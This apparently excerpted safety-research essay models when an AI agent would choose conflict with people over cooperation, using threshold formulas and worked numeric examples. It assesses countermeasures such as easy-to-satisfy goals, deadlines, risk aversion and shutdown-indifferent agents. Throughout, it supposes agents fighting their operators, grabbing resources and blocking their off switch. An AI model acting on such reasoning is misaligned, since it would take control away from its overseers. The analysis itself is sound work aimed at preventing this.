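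Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for predicting what agents will do, except those with a good chance of near-absolute power. This may limit its use in a world where no agent can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure has serious consequences. Answering that requires assumptions about how the agent acquired its goals and what it would risk.

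A rough calculation shows how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose the agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, and winning would let it choose from about a hundred outcomes. If cooperation leads to one random outcome and failure to another, an agent with a 10% chance of winning tries to win 55% of the time. Failure hardly deters it, because it is as likely to prefer failure to cooperation as the reverse. If cooperation instead lets the agent choose from ten of those outcomes, including the one that failure would bring, it tries to win 10% of the time, or 18% if its chance of winning is 50%.

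### When does conflict pay?

We can be more definite if we know what the agent stands to gain. Let C be the value to it of cooperating with people, W the value of winning a conflict with them, and F the value of trying and failing. If the agent wins with probability p, conflict pays when p·W + (1−p)·F is greater than C. This means that p must exceed

p* = (C−F)/(W−F).

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that these drives are less threatening in AI systems that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. Because such a system is less likely to win, it also has less motive to fight.

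If C is 50, F is 0 and W is 100, the threshold is 50%. An agent with a 60% chance of winning gains 10 units more on average by fighting than by cooperating. If people reduce its chance to 40%, it would lose 10 units on average by fighting and should cooperate. The probability that people lose a conflict therefore falls from 60% to zero, not just to 40%. This assumes that the agent judges its chances correctly. An overconfident agent would still attack and usually fail.

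| Change from the example | C | F | W | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Better terms for cooperating | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80% |
| Heavier losses from failing | 50 | −50 | 100 | 67% |
| Larger prize for winning | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Very little from cooperating | 2 | 0 | 100 | 2% |

The threshold also explains why the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model so readily chooses force over trade. They find that an agent trades with people only if trade brings in more than force would. Since nothing can fail in their model, p is 1, and the agent uses force whenever W is greater than C.

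Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. Suppose an agent wants 1,000 units of some resource and has no use for more. Once it has been given 900, risking them to get the full 1,000 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%, however much the rest of the world contains. If the agent instead valued every unit equally and could win a million, the same gift would raise this threshold to only 0.09%.

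Risk can make a modest goal harder to satisfy, though. Suppose an agent wants at least one copy of a document to exist in a century. It can store copies at different sites, each of which independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed by then. Three sites give a 99.9% chance that a copy survives, and six give 99.9999%. If the agent wants to maximize that chance, it always has a reason to acquire another site.

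An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success can stop at two sites. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea, known as satisficing, to the economist Herbert Simon. They doubt that it is safe, because the target sets only a minimum chance of success, and an agent could also meet it by building a powerful second agent that does not stop.

### Agents that expect little from cooperation

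A low chance of winning discourages conflict only if the agent has something to lose. Consider an agent that wants the far deposit of 1,000 units in twenty years. As long as it cooperates, it faces a constant annual hazard λ of shutdown. Winning a conflict now would secure the deposit, and failing would leave it with nothing. C is then 1,000·exp(−20λ), so

p* = exp(−20λ).

Fighting for the deposit is worthwhile if the agent's chance of winning exceeds its chance of surviving until the deposit yields a return. At a hazard of 5% the agent needs a 37% chance of winning, and at 15% it needs only 5%. If it is sure that its operators will shut it down first, any chance of winning is enough. A higher hazard therefore makes a distant resource less worth waiting for and also makes the agent willing to fight for it at worse odds.

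As before, only the danger that winning would remove affects the threshold. If winning would reduce the hazard only from 15% to 10%, the threshold goes back up to 37%.

Shulman proposes that people make systems easy to satisfy and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an agent gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning. Credibility matters because an agent also discounts promises for the risk that they will be broken. Suppose the operators promise it 500 units in ten years, winning is worth 1,000 and failure is worth nothing. If the agent trusts them completely, trying to win is the better option only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it sees a 7% annual hazard that they will break the promise, the 500 units are worth 248 to it and that threshold drops to about 25%. Delivering the units in yearly instalments would help, because the agent would wait the full ten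 years for only part of the total.

Some agents would be hard to satisfy with any compromise. An agent that cares about only one outcome, like the one in Tarsney's example, gains nothing from a compromise that excludes that outcome, so C is no better than F and p* is zero.

### Short horizons

A designer could give an agent a goal with a deadline, such as finishing as much work as possible by tonight. Resources that it can't use before then have no value to it, however large they are. Steep discounting has a similar effect but is less reliable, because a large enough reward can outweigh the discount. At a γ of 0.9, an agent with no other risks would still pursue a reward 131 steps away if it were worth a million times what the agent gave up now to get it.

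A deadline also limits preparation. Under the earlier assumption that t years of preparation give a chance of success of 1 − exp(−0.2t), the agent has a 1.7% chance after a month and an 18% chance after a year. If p* is 50%, it needs about three and a half years before an attempt is worthwhile. The deadline makes winning worth less too, because it leaves the agent less time to use what it wins.

The drawback is that the agent does nothing for the sake of later results. With a five-year deadline, it would always take the 100 units when offered the two deposits. Its operators could divide a twenty-year project into monthly tasks and reward the agent for each one, but they would then have to judge every month whether the project was on course, and the agent's only goal would be a favorable judgment.

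The main objection to deadlines is that capable systems may not need much time. If a better system could prepare as much in a day as this one does in a year, the safe period would shrink to three and a half days. An agent near its deadline also has little future to protect, which made the assistant reckless in the last round of the goodwill game. Designers could shorten deadlines as systems improve. That may work for a system that answers one request at a time, but it is harder to see how it would work for an agent whose customers want it to run a project for months.

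### Risk-averse agents

Designers could also make agents risk-averse, so that a gamble on a huge prize would attract them less. Suppose an agent's utility from x units of a resource is 1 − exp(−x/100), so each additional 100 units adds only 37% as much utility as the 100 before. The agent can cooperate and receive 100 units for certain, or fight and receive 10,000 if it wins and nothing if it loses. A risk-neutral agent would fight if its chance of winning were above 1%, but the risk-averse agent would need a chance above 63%. Raising the guarantee to 300 units raises the risk-averse agent's threshold to 95%. Operators would have to guarantee a risk-neutral agent 9,500 units to raise its threshold that high.

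An agent that prefers a certain 100 units of resources to a 50% chance of 300 would turn down many projects that its operators want. The gamble is worth 50 units more on average, so a company with hundreds of independent projects would rather take it each time. The agent's designers might try to make it cautious about resources that it controls itself and neutral about the results of its work, but they would then need a reliable way to separate the two.

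Risk aversion does not help make an agent cooperate if cooperation is also a gamble. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting 100 units if it cooperates and a 20% chance of getting 100 units if it fights. Because the prize is the same, the agent will fight however risk-averse it is. People could make cooperation safe by guaranteeing the payment, but this works only if the agent believes the guarantee.

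It is also hard to check that training has produced the intended caution. With the utility function above, an even chance of 2 units or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 0.995 units, compared with 1 for a risk-neutral agent. The two agents would behave almost identically in tests with small stakes, and tests with imaginary large stakes work only if the agent takes them seriously. A designer could make the caution show up in small tests by having the utility function level off after a few units, but the agent would then refuse even more of the gambles that its operators want it to take.

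### Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that ignore the chance of shutdown when they choose. For example, suppose an agent earns 10 units a day, and its operators will switch it off after either one day or two. If it leaves the off switch alone, it has a 90% chance of getting only one day. It can lower that chance to 10% by spending 1 unit to block the switch.

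An ordinary agent compares the averages. Leaving the switch alone gives 0.9·10 + 0.1·20 = 11 units and blocking it gives 0.1·9 + 0.9·19 = 18, so the agent blocks it. An agent of the proposed kind compares the two options separately for each length of run. Leaving the switch alone gives it 10 units rather than 9 if it runs for one day, and 20 rather than 19 if it runs for two, so it has no reason to block the switch. When one option is better for short runs and another for long runs, the agent can combine the results using fixed weights that its actions do not change.

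An agent that ignores shutdown when planning will sometimes plan badly. Suppose 6 percentage points of the 15% hazard on the two deposits come from shutdown. The agent counts only the other 9 points, values the far deposit at 165 units and the near one at 91, and chooses the far one. The true average values are 50 and 86, so its operators lose 36 units on average. They can avoid this by putting their own estimate of the shutdown dates into the fixed weights. The agent would then discount the far deposit correctly and still gain nothing by trying to change the dates. Designers would also have to distinguish shutdown from accidents, because an agent that treated a fire in its data centre as a shutdown would not pay for backups.

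The more serious objection is that more resources can be useful to the agent whichever day it stops. It may still strip resources from a region it doesn't care about, or prevent people from interfering with its work except by switching it off. A supporter can reply that people could stop such an agent as soon as they noticed what it was doing. How much protection that gives depends on how quickly they notice and whether they can undo the damage.
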